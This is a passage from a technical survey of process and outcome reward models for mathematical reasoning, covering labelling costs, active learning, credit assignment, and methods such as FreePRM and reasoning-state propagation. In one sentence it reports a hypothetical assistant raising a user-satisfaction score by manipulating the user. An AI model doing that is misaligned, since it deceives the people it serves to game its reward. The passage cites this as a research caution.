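Most phase 1 solutions ended correctly because they continued only from steps that labellers had approved or written, although many of the alternative steps were wrong. This method used labellers' time poorly, because the alternatives were often nearly identical and labellers spent long periods supervising solutions that contained nothing of interest. In phase 2, the researchers mostly picked solutions with wrong answers, for reasons explained below.

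Before starting phase 2, each labeller had to answer 30 quality-control questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues required the same accuracy on a test of four solutions, which is much easier to pass by luck. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a labeller who is right half the time would pass the four-solution test about 31% of the time and the 30-question test about 0.3% of the time.

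Lightman and colleagues kept checking labellers' work after the test. Phase 2 ran in ten rounds, and in each one they mixed 10 to 20 problems with known labels into the ordinary work. They removed labellers whose quality fell too low and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the others. Labellers answered these problems as part of their paid work, so the checks added to the cost but not to the training data.

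Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a reference solution because the researchers worried it would bias them towards one path to the answer, which is close to the trouble Uesato and colleagues had with corrections. As a result, a labeller who can't solve the problem has to judge every step without a solution to consult.

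### Harder problems take longer and need more people

Zheng and colleagues had experts label the solutions in ProcessBench. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an examination, but they still hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem themselves. This made them slower and less accurate, even though they only had to find mistakes in an existing solution. The researchers then gave them reference solutions, but told them to keep checking each step of the solution they were labeling.

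Three experts labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. When five experts produced no group of three, the researchers discarded the solution. The share of solutions on which the first three experts agreed fell as the problems got harder:

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions |
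|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is higher for flawless solutions partly because two people who both find a solution flawed can still choose different steps. The percentages also leave out the discarded solutions, about 30% of the total, so experts' real agreement was lower.

Having several experts label each solution, and then discarding some solutions, increases the amount of reading required. The agreement figures imply that the solutions Zheng and colleagues kept were read an average of 3.5 times each. If the discarded solutions took five readings each, the whole project needed about 5.6 readings for every solution in the finished set. Discarding also affects what the set can test, because it removes the solutions that experts find hardest to agree on.

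Adding annotators doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In fewer than 1% of cases, the experts agreed that a solution had no errors even though its final answer didn't match the reference answer. Most of these cases involved Olympiad-level problems. Zheng and colleagues dropped them too, which they could do only because the problems had reference answers.

Written proofs usually have no final answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had annotators label every step of 200 solutions to recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam competition and similar contests. Most of the problems were open-ended. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could use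 the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Even so, grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, and the longest took up to four hours.

A step in a proof can be hard to judge even if nothing in it is false. When a solver uses a theorem to get a result, Pandit and colleagues instruct annotators to confirm that the problem meets all the theorem's conditions and that the solver has applied it correctly. If the solver writes that case 2 follows by a similar argument to case 1, the annotator has to work out whether it does, which may require doing the whole of case 2. The length of a solution is therefore only a rough guide to how long it takes to label.

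The four projects used different ways of helping annotators and checking their work:

| Project | Annotators | Help with the mathematics | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 21 who passed a four-solution test | reference solution | two annotators for 20% of training problems |
| Lightman and colleagues | labellers who passed a 30-question test | final answer only | known questions mixed into the work |
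| Zheng and colleagues | experts with doctoral-level training | reference solution and answer | three to five annotators per solution |
| Pandit and colleagues | 52, mostly with graduate degrees | official solution and software | three rounds of review |

The expense continues after the first set of labels is finished. Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions from a single solver, based on GPT-4, to get the most value from the labels. A newer solver makes different mistakes, and its solutions may be longer or use methods that never appear in the labelled data. Researchers can still train on the old labels, but they need some new ones to check whether the reward model works on the new solver's solutions.

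A new subject also requires new annotators. Uesato and colleagues kept to one dataset because recruiting and training people for each task would have been expensive. Outside mathematics, *OSReward* (2026) describes a test set for reward models that judge how well an AI system has operated a computer. Six graduate students first had to learn the applications by using them, and three of them then judged each recorded attempt and explained their verdicts in writing. Including reviews by three senior researchers, the work took roughly 800 hours, even though the annotators judged each attempt as a whole rather than labeling every step.

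### Estimating the cost

Lightman and colleagues don't report how long the labelling of PRM800K took or what it cost, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. Assume that a labeller spent 5 minutes on each solution and earned 30 dollars an hour. Then:

- time: 101,599 × 5 / 60 ≈ 8,470 hours
- wages: 8,470 × $30 ≈ $254,000
- wages per usable label: $254,000 / 800,000 ≈ $0.32

The calculation includes solutions the researchers later discarded, because people were paid to read those too. It leaves out recruitment, software, the labelling company's charges and the researchers' time. The total of 8,470 hours is about four years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year.

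The 5 minutes and the 30 dollars are both assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. Figures from two recent projects suggest how far off they might be. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for PRMs in logical and scientific reasoning, reports that annotators in a pilot study needed about 10 minutes per item and earned 2 dollars for each, or 12 dollars an hour. Pandit and colleagues report much longer grading and review times, which add up to 153 minutes per solution. That is 510 hours for 200 solutions, which matches their reported total of more than 500. They obtained 1,860 step labels, so each label took about 16 minutes on average.

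The next table applies different times and wages to the same 101,599 solutions, assuming that 800,000 labels are usable in every case.

| Assumption | Minutes per solution | Hourly wage | Hours | Total wages | Per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading | 2 | $30 | 3,390 | $102,000 | $0.13 |
| Main estimate | 5 | $30 | 8,470 | $254,000 | $0.32 |
| Time and pay from *LSR-Ben* | 10 | $12 | 16,900 | $203,000 | $0.25 |
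| Slower reading by better-paid labellers | 15 | $40 | 25,400 | $1.02 million | $1.27 |
| Time from Pandit and colleagues | 153 | $30 | 259,000 | $7.8 million | $9.72 |
| The same time at an expert's wage | 153 | $60 | 259,000 | $15.5 million | $19.43 |

For problems like those in MATH, wages of between 100,000 and 1 million dollars seem plausible. A large company can pay that once, but few university groups could, and nobody would want to pay it again for every new solver. The last two rows are unrealistic, since 259,000 hours is about 130 years of full-time work. They help explain why expert labels on Olympiad-level solutions exist mainly in small test sets.

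The price per label can also be misleading. Pandit and colleagues paid for three reviews and for a label on every step, including those after the first error. A project that accepted less reliable labels could be much cheaper, but a reward model trained on them would learn their errors, and a test set with wrong labels would penalise a model when it was right.

### Spending a labelling budget well

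The simplest way to reduce labelling work is to stop at the first error. In ProcessBench, many of the errors in GSM8K and MATH solutions occur within the first four steps, so a labeller who stops at the first error can often skip the rest of the solution. This doesn't reduce the work for solutions without errors, which a person has to read to the end.

A larger saving comes from choosing which solutions people read. If a solution contains an obvious blunder, the PRM probably gives it a low score already, and a human label adds little. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scores highly but which end in a wrong answer. A program can find these at almost no cost, and except for the occasional solution it misgrades, the PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in each. The labeller has to find that step. Choosing examples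 to label according to what the model has yet to learn is called active learning.

In each round of phase 2, the researchers sampled solutions to every problem, ranked them with their best PRM, and sent the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions to labellers. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far and began the next round. They couldn't afford to label a second large set at random for comparison, so they tested active learning in a smaller experiment with no human labellers. The PRM they had trained on PRM800K, here called the large PRM, took the place of the people. The other models were small, with roughly 200 times less computation in their initial training than GPT-4. The experiment went as follows:

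1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. From these, they chose a fixed number per problem. Of the chosen solutions, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring ones among all that remained, whatever their answers.
4. The large PRM labelled the steps of each chosen solution up to the first error. It counted a step as wrong if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The threshold was low because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels.
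5. They trained a new small PRM on these labels and measured how often it picked a correct answer from 500 samples.

They repeated this with training sets of different sizes, and did the same with randomly chosen solutions. They fitted a line to each set of results and, by comparing the slopes, estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The model trained on the largest actively chosen set, which had 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, did slightly worse than the line predicted. Their explanation is that taking such a large share of the solutions left little room to be selective, and that the chosen solutions weren't diverse enough.

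If the factor of 2.6 also held for human labellers, a randomly chosen set as useful as PRM800K would have cost about $660,000 instead of $254,000 under the main estimate. The saving was probably smaller, because the factor counts labelled solutions and a labelling company charges for hours. A person probably needs longer to find a mistake in a convincing solution than an obvious one, and is more likely to miss it, while the large PRM does the same amount of computation for both. The large PRM also consistently misses some kinds of mistakes, and the experiment treated its labels as correct.

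The experiment does not support retraining between rounds, a central part of the real project. Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selector as labels accumulated, but this was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from a selector trained once. They still expect some form of repeated retraining to help, but acknowledge having no concrete evidence for it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, later halved the number of labels needed by selecting solutions on which the PRM was uncertain, though their annotator was also a language model.

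Concentrating on wrong answers also limits the number of false positive solutions in PRM800K, because only 14.2% of its solutions end in a correct answer. Adding more would be expensive. A program can find wrong answers at almost no cost, but to find a false positive, people would have to read many sound solutions to the end. The low kappa reported by Uesato and colleagues suggests that labelers would often disagree about which solutions were flawed.

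## What a reward model learns about steps from final-answer labels

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a score after every step, although it learns only from labels on final answers. These scores agree with human step labels surprisingly often, but not often enough to locate errors reliably on hard problems.

### The same target at every position

An ORM's training data uses a solution's outcome label as the target throughout the solution. Uesato and colleagues place it after each step, and Lightman and colleagues place it at every token. So even the correct first line of solution B to the pen problem has a target of 0.

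The ORM can still learn that the first line is good, because the same line begins many other solutions. Suppose 100 training solutions start with 3 × 12 = 36, and 85 of them go on to reach 60. The same prefix then has the target 1 in 85 cases and 0 in 15. The ORM can't match all of these, so training moves its output towards the number with the lowest average loss. If *V* is the share of cases with target 1 and *r* is the output, then

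average loss = −[*V* log *r* + (1 − *V*) log(1 − *r*)]

The derivative with respect to *r* is −*V*/*r* + (1 − *V*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *V*. Squared error has its minimum at the same point. The ideal output at a prefix is therefore the prefix's value, which is the probability that the solver reaches the correct answer from there. With the values assumed earlier for solution B, an ideal ORM would output 0.85, 0.05 and 0.00. These scores show where the error is, even though B's own targets were all 0.

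This holds only if the training solutions are a representative sample of the solver's output. Lightman and colleagues sampled uniformly and did not rebalance correct and incorrect solutions. If they had discarded three quarters of the incorrect solutions, the ideal output for a prefix with a value of 0.20 would have risen to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.50.

A bigger practical difficulty is that a long prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, so the ORM has to estimate its value from similar text, which takes a lot of training. Uesato and colleagues needed about 20 times as many training steps for their ORM as for fine-tuning the solver on written solutions. They think one reason is that the ORM learns from one token per step, while the solver learns from hundreds of tokens per solution.

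At the end of a solution, the value is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An ideal ORM would give solution C a final score of 1, since C reaches 60 despite two wrong lines. It therefore could not distinguish false positive solutions from sound ones. An imperfect ORM could help find them only if its errors happened to lower their scores.

### Agreement with human step labels

Uesato and colleagues found signs of this when they compared their ORM's predictions with two sets of labels on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. The human step labels recorded whether all the steps so far were correct, and the outcome labels were the kind the ORM had learned from. The ORM agreed with the human labels on 85% of steps and with the outcome labels on 77%.

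Part of this gap follows from the mathematics above. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, the first four steps have the human label "correct" and the outcome label "incorrect". A good estimate of value is usually high on those four steps, so it agrees with the human labels. The ORM could match the human labels in this way without checking the reasoning in any deeper sense.

The comparison on the last step alone is better evidence. On that step, the two sets of labels differ only for false positive solutions. An ideal ORM would match the outcome labels perfectly, but Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM agreed more with the human labels. It must therefore have classified more than half of the false positives as incorrect. There were probably few of these among the 162 solutions, so the result is only suggestive.

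Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. An ORM would have to solve the pen problem internally to check the answer 60 directly, but it needs only one subtraction to detect that 36 − 6 = 20 is wrong, and wrong subtractions usually lead to wrong answers. An ORM that learns this shortcut will also give low scores to the rare solutions in which errors cancel.

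The solutions the ORM selects support this explanation. With majority voting, which picks at random among the solutions that reach the winning answer, 11.4% of the selected solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. When Uesato and colleagues used the ORM to weight the votes and pick the solution, that share fell to 4.4%. An ORM that scored only final answers could not distinguish between solutions that end in the same number.

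Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. Their example is an assistant scored on user satisfaction, which might raise its score by manipulating the user. A reward model trained on those scores could learn to favour manipulation.

The assumption also weakens within mathematics as problems get harder, because correct answers then come with flawed reasoning more often. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this pattern for a 7-billion-parameter solver. As such cases become more common, detecting the flaws is less useful to an ORM for predicting whether the final answer is correct.

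An ORM that agrees on 85% of steps may also often fail to find the first error in a solution. If the disagreements were independent, it would get every label right in only 27% of eight-step solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, on ProcessBench by separately scoring successively longer portions of each solution. Its average F1 was 38.9, higher than that of several 7- and 8-billion-parameter process reward models (PRMs), but a PRM of the same size as the ORM scored 78.3. Even on GSM8K, the ORM judged only 46.1% of the flawless solutions to be error-free. It normally scores complete solutions, so unfinished ones may have been unfamiliar input.

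### Trace errors after training the solver

Uesato and colleagues also used reward models to train solvers, and had people check the solvers' reasoning. They started with two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model. The prompted version had only five worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned version was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. With the final-answer reward, the solver learned to imitate its own samples that reached the correct answer. With the ORM reward, it imitated the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With the PRM reward, it imitated a solution built one step at a time by keeping the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for each step.

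The table shows all ten systems evaluated for trace errors. The lower end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both annotators found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did.

| Starting solver | Reward in training | Choice among samples | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | final answer | majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
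| Prompted | final answer | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | none | majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuned | none | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned | none | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuned | final answer | majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuned | final answer | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
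| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise three of these trace error rates: 12.4% with the final-answer reward, 5.5% with the ORM reward, and 3.8% with the PRM reward. (The first figure is from their results table; their conclusion gives 12.7%.) They infer that low trace error requires either step labels or a reward model that imitates them.

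The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is a fair comparison because both systems started from the prompted solver and used an ORM to choose among samples. The system trained with human step labels reached 3.8%, but it started from the fine-tuned solver, so its result can't be compared directly with those two. Training the fine-tuned solver with the ORM reward gave 3.4%, so these results don't show that human step labels reduced trace errors any further. The human-written solutions used for fine-tuning seem to have mattered more. With the final-answer reward and an ORM choosing among samples, trace error was 12.4% from the prompted solver and 3.7% from the fine-tuned one.

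The ranges weaken even the fair comparison, because the ORM reward's whole advantage comes from solutions that one annotator rejected and the other accepted. If a solution counts as flawed only when both annotators found a mistake, the final-answer reward did slightly better, with 2.1% of solutions flawed against 2.6% for the ORM reward. That is a difference of about one solution in a sample of 200.

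Some of the flaws are open to dispute. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. A solver trained on final answers correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but between these calculations it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which is nonsense.

Uesato and colleagues had step labels on only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM and fine-tuned it at one-twentieth of the learning rate. This also made the two models unlikely to behave very differently.

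Final-answer error depended little on whether the solver had learned from written solutions or from final answers. With majority voting, it was 22.3% for the solver fine-tuned on written solutions and 23.5% for the prompted solver trained on final answers. Training on final answers needed one to four tokens of human-written answer per problem, while training on written solutions needed hundreds. Results on pre-algebra problems from MATH also showed no clear pattern. The fine-tuned solver had 65.4% error when the ORM chose the answer and 67.7% when the PRM did.

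A reward model's confidence may be more useful when the solver reasons better. When Uesato and colleagues let the fine-tuned solver skip the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, error fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. The reduction was about fivefold with either the ORM or the PRM, but only threefold for the prompted solver trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence may be more reliable when correct answers usually come with correct steps, but they say this needs more investigation.

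### When a score can separate good steps from bad

An ORM can locate an error only if the error lowers the value noticeably. If the solver reaches the right answer from 70% of correct prefixes and 5% of flawed ones, an ideal ORM outputs 0.70 until the first error and 0.05 after it, so a cut-off of 0.5 locates the error. On a harder problem, where the two rates are 10% and 5%, every score is below 0.5, so the same cut-off flags the first step of every solution, including the flawless ones.

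| Situation (invented values) | Correct prefix | Flawed prefix | Result of a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate problem | 0.70 | 0.05 | finds the error |
| Hard problem | 0.10 | 0.05 | flags correct steps |
| Easy problem, with a solver that rechecks its work | 0.95 | 0.60 | misses the error |

Changing the cut-off doesn't solve this. A cut-off of 0.075 works for the hard problem but misses the error in the easy one, while a cut-off of 0.8 works for the easy problem but fails on the hard one. Using the relative drop in value between steps would help, because it doesn't depend on the starting level, but the ORM would still have to estimate small values accurately.

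Comparing the success rates of two partial solutions takes far more data on hard problems, where both rates are low. Outcome labels are random draws, so a success rate estimated from a few solutions is unreliable. Separating rates of 10% and 5% by two standard errors takes about 220 solutions for each partial solution, while separating 70% and 5% takes only a handful. An outcome reward model can pool similar partial solutions from different problems to get enough data, but only if it can already recognise which ones have similar chances of success.

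A single label also carries less evidence about a step when the problem is hard. If the chance of a right final answer is 70% after a correct prefix and 5% after a flawed one, a wrong answer is 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.2 times as likely after the flawed prefix. On a hard problem, where the chances are 10% and 5%, it is only 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 times as likely, so a wrong answer is almost no evidence against any particular step.

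### The credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a bad outcome. If an eight-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the first error could be in any of the eight steps. A first-error label identifies which one. An ORM has to narrow it down by comparing solutions, for example by learning that solutions with a certain faulty calculation nearly always fail.

We can express the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. We assume that the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any of the eight steps, and that there are no false positives.

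| Solver's success rate | Outcome label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 2.50 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 3.14 bits |

At a 5% success rate, the outcome label is nearly always "incorrect", so it carries little information. The first-error label carries about 11 times as much. Lightman and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that one more negative outcome label adds little because most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere. They believe easier credit assignment explains why their PRM did well.

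Credit assignment can't be the only difference between the PRM and the ORM, unless it also matters for rare errors on problems that the solver usually gets right. If it were the only difference, the PRM's advantage should be small on easy problems, but Lightman and colleagues divided the test problems into five groups by difficulty and found an advantage in every group. On the easiest problems, the ORM did slightly worse as the number of samples grew, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored too highly. The PRM was much more robust on the same samples.

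### The comparison by Lightman and colleagues

In Lightman and colleagues' main experiment, the ORM and the PRM chose among the same 1,860 samples per problem. The ORM chose a correct answer for 72.4% of the 500 test problems and the PRM for 78.2%, a difference of 29 problems. The gap widened as the number of samples increased. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting.

The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. Choosing among 100 samples, it was right on 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM beat majority voting only on the competition problems, by 49.1% to 32.8%, and did worse than voting on each of the other three subjects.

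Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM and the ORM on different sets of solutions because they wanted the strongest model of each kind. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which contains mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. The ORM learned from 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than PRM800K that doesn't overlap with it. The researchers expected an ORM trained only on PRM800K solutions to do worse because few of those solutions reach the right answer. Adding uniform samples to the PRM800K solutions didn't improve the ORM.

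To compare the labels themselves, they ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model learned from the same solutions. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small solver, and they again used the large PRM in place of human labellers. Each set of solutions had three kinds of labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error
- outcome labels from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct
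- outcome labels from a program that checked the final answer

Solutions A, B and C show how these labels differ, assuming that the large PRM makes no mistakes.

| Solution | Step labels | Outcome from the large PRM | Outcome from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, correct, correct | correct | correct |
| B | correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| C | correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |

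The two kinds of outcome label differ only for false positives such as C. The step labels and the large PRM's outcome labels agree on which solutions are sound, but only the step labels show where the error is. The experiment therefore separates the harm from false positives from the harm of not knowing where the error is.

When choosing among 500 samples, the models trained on step labels did clearly better than both kinds of ORM at every training set size. The ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline, because they think false positives are unusually common in MATH. But for anyone who wants to avoid human labels, the final-answer check is the more relevant baseline, because the large PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

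This experiment gives the best evidence that step labels help beyond correcting false positives. Its main weakness is that one model supplied all the step labels. That model's consistent judgments may be easier for a small PRM to learn than people's less regular ones, which would exaggerate the advantage of step labels.

### Reconciling the two papers

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between supervising steps and supervising final answers, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of step supervision. In their small experiment, a model trained on a few step-labelled solutions performed about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions, and step labels gave better results only when the two sets were closer in size.

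The label counts fit this account. Uesato and colleagues had outcome labels on about 683,000 solutions (96 for each of 7,118 problems) and step labels on only 1,560 solutions. That ratio is more than 400 to 1, compared with roughly 10 to 1 in the main experiment of Lightman and colleagues. On this reading, the 2022 result shows that a step label is worth far more than an outcome label, since so few step labels matched so many outcome labels.

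There are at least two other possible reasons. The PRM of Uesato and colleagues began as a copy of their ORM, so it had already learned from the 683,000 outcome labels, and its results do not show what 1,560 step-labelled solutions could achieve alone. GSM8K is also much easier than MATH, so errors lower the value sharply and false positives are rare, both of which favour the ORM. The amount of step supervision remains the best-supported explanation, because Lightman and colleagues varied it while keeping the problems and the solver fixed.

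### FreePRM

More recent work tries to get better step scores from the same outcome labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts as an ORM does, by giving every step the outcome label of its solution, and calls these pseudo-labels because many are wrong. To allow for doubt, its model outputs a "buffer" probability at each step, alongside the probabilities that the step is right or wrong. The three add up to 1.

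For a step with the pseudo-label "correct", the loss is −log(right + buffer), and for a step with the pseudo-label "incorrect", it is −log(wrong + buffer). The buffer counts towards either label, so probability placed there can prevent a large loss when the label contradicts the text. For example, the first line of solution B is correct but has the pseudo-label "incorrect". If the model outputs 0.30 for right, 0.10 for wrong and 0.60 for buffer, the loss is −log 0.70 = 0.36. It would be −log 0.10 = 2.30 if the buffer didn't count.

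A model could make every loss zero by putting all its probability in the buffer, but it would then learn nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore include the buffer with a probability equal to the buffer itself. In the example, the loss is 0.36 with the buffer (probability 0.60) and 2.30 without it (probability 0.40), averaging 1.14.

Their proof that this prevents the collapse has a sign error. The derivative they obtain for the average loss is negative, so gradient descent would increase the buffer further. The method can still work, because training software doesn't normally pass gradients through a random draw. Without those gradients, the update moves probability towards the pseudo-label each time the draw leaves the buffer out.

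They also leave the buffer out at the last step and give that step more weight in the loss, because its pseudo-label is the most reliable. Tripling the weight helped more than adding the buffer. In tests with a fifth of the training data, average ProcessBench F1 was 28.5 with neither change, 34.3 with the randomly included buffer, and 49.1 when the last step also had three times the weight. With five times the weight, it fell to 35.9. F1 also fell and then rose as the amount of data increased, from 49.1 with a fifth of it to 41.7 with two fifths and 53.0 with all of it. These swings suggest that training is unstable.

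Sun and colleagues compare FreePRM's final score of 53.0 with 28.9 for a "fully supervised" PRM. That PRM learned from the automatic labels in the Math-Shepherd dataset, which come from completing solutions many times, so the comparison doesn't show that outcome labels beat human ones. Zhang and colleagues report exactly the same scores for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, overall and on each part of ProcessBench. The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K has an F1 of 56.5, slightly above FreePRM, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

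| Part of ProcessBench | FreePRM | Math-Shepherd labels | Human labels (PRM800K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 58.8 | 31.6 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.0 | 13.7 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 40.1 | 7.7 | 44.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 28.9 | 56.5 |

Compared with the model trained on human labels, FreePRM does better on grade-school problems and worse on the other three parts. This pattern would be expected if outcome labels are more informative about steps when errors usually make the final answer wrong. However, FreePRM's training problems included GSM8K, while PRM800K covers only MATH, so familiarity could also explain FreePRM's lead on grade-school problems.

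The score of 53.0 may also be somewhat optimistic. Sun and colleagues found that F1 on ProcessBench was highest at a cut-off of 0.9 and dropped sharply above it. If they used ProcessBench to choose the cut-off for their main result, performance on new solutions would probably be lower.

FreePRM can still find specific errors. One example in the paper asks how many ways 14 delegates from three countries can sit in a row if each country's delegates stay together. The solver set up the problem correctly but got 3,104,400 from a multiplication that should give 3,110,400. FreePRM scored the two correct steps 0.97 and 0.99 and the faulty multiplication 0.11. This is a selected example, but it shows that a model trained only on final-answer labels can give a low score to the step where a small arithmetic error occurs.

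### Reasoning state propagation

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) connects the steps to the outcome in another way. It treats the solution as being in one of two states after each step, valid or invalid, where invalid means that it contains an error nobody has yet corrected. The model predicts two probabilities for each step: that the step breaks a valid solution, and that it repairs an invalid one. The probability *p*ₜ that the solution is valid after step *t* is then

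*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

starting from *p*₀ = 1. An outcome label supervises only the final probability. Because that probability depends on all the earlier ones, training also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps.

Here is the calculation for a solution that begins like B but then corrects itself, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Break | Repair | Probability valid |
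|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Checking: 36 − 6 is 30, not 32 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 × 2 = 60 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The final answer is correct, and the final probability of 0.94 fits that label well even though the model gives the second step, the wrong subtraction, a low score. If repair were impossible, the final probability would be 0.09, and training would push the model to score the wrong subtraction as correct. An ORM has a similar problem because its target is 1 at every step of this solution, including the wrong one.

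The main version of the method trains on both outcome labels and human step labels, with the step labels taken from a fifth of PRM800K. Each training batch contains one step-labelled solution for every three outcome-labelled ones. Another reward model had already filtered the outcome-labelled data, which probably removed some false positives. The next table compares this version with other ways of training on these labels. Best-of-N accuracy is an average over six solvers and five sample sizes on MATH-500.

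| Method | Human step labels | Outcome labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | yes | no | 56.6 | 69.1% |
| ORM with a target at every step | no | yes | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| PRM with an extra outcome target at the last step | yes | yes | 61.5 | 73.6% |
| State propagation | yes | no | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| State propagation | no | yes | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| State propagation | yes | yes | 65.8 | 74.4% |

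With outcome labels alone, state propagation scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, about the same as an ordinary PRM trained on human labels and far above the ORM's 37.6. The biggest difference between the two outcome-trained models is that the ORM is trained to predict the outcome at every step, while state propagation applies the outcome only at the end. FreePRM, too, gained most from emphasising the last step. Copying the outcome to every step seems to be a poor way to teach a model to locate errors, although it works well for choosing answers.

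It is less clear that the benefit comes from the chain of states. The formula is equivalent to *p*ₜ = repairₜ + κₜ × *p*ₜ₋₁, where κₜ = 1 − breakₜ − repairₜ. If κ is zero, the score does not depend on the earlier state, and the model is an ordinary classifier of prefixes. In the trained model, the median κ was only 0.092. Each later step multiplies the outcome label's influence on a given step by κ, so at the median κ that influence falls below 1% of its full strength two steps before the end.

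Blocking this influence during training still lowered F1 from 65.8 to 61.8. The signal may have been stronger early in training, before the model settled on small values of κ, or a minority of steps with large values may account for most of the effect. Removing the possibility of repair lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, as expected, since the human labels in PRM800K stop at the first error and contain almost no repairs.

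In the table, the ordinary PRM finds errors much better than the ORM, but the ORM chooses answers better. The experiment used only a fifth of PRM800K and ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which may explain why its result differs from that of Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM chose better answers than their ORM. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking by the last step suits models trained on value and puts PRMs trained on correctness at a disadvantage. The ordinary PRM would probably have chosen better answers if the experiment had used the product or the minimum of the step scores.

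The type of solution matters too. One of the six solvers had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought and often corrects itself. A single random sample from this solver was correct 51.6% of the time. The ordinary PRM did worse, at 46.0%, while the ORM reached 62.4%. The PRM probably penalised solutions for errors they later repaired, which an ORM is not trained to do.

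Adding more outcome labels helped the model guide a search towards correct answers but did little to improve its ability to find the first wrong step. When the researchers went from one outcome-labelled solution per step-labelled solution to nine, beam search accuracy rose from about 69% to above 72%. The F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, stayed roughly level.

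## Step scores computed from likelihoods

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the text's likelihood. One way to get step scores from likelihoods is to train a copy of a language model on outcome labels and compare its likelihoods with the original's. Another is to measure how much a step changes the likelihood of the right answer. Neither method requires human step labels or completing each partial solution many times to see how often it succeeds.

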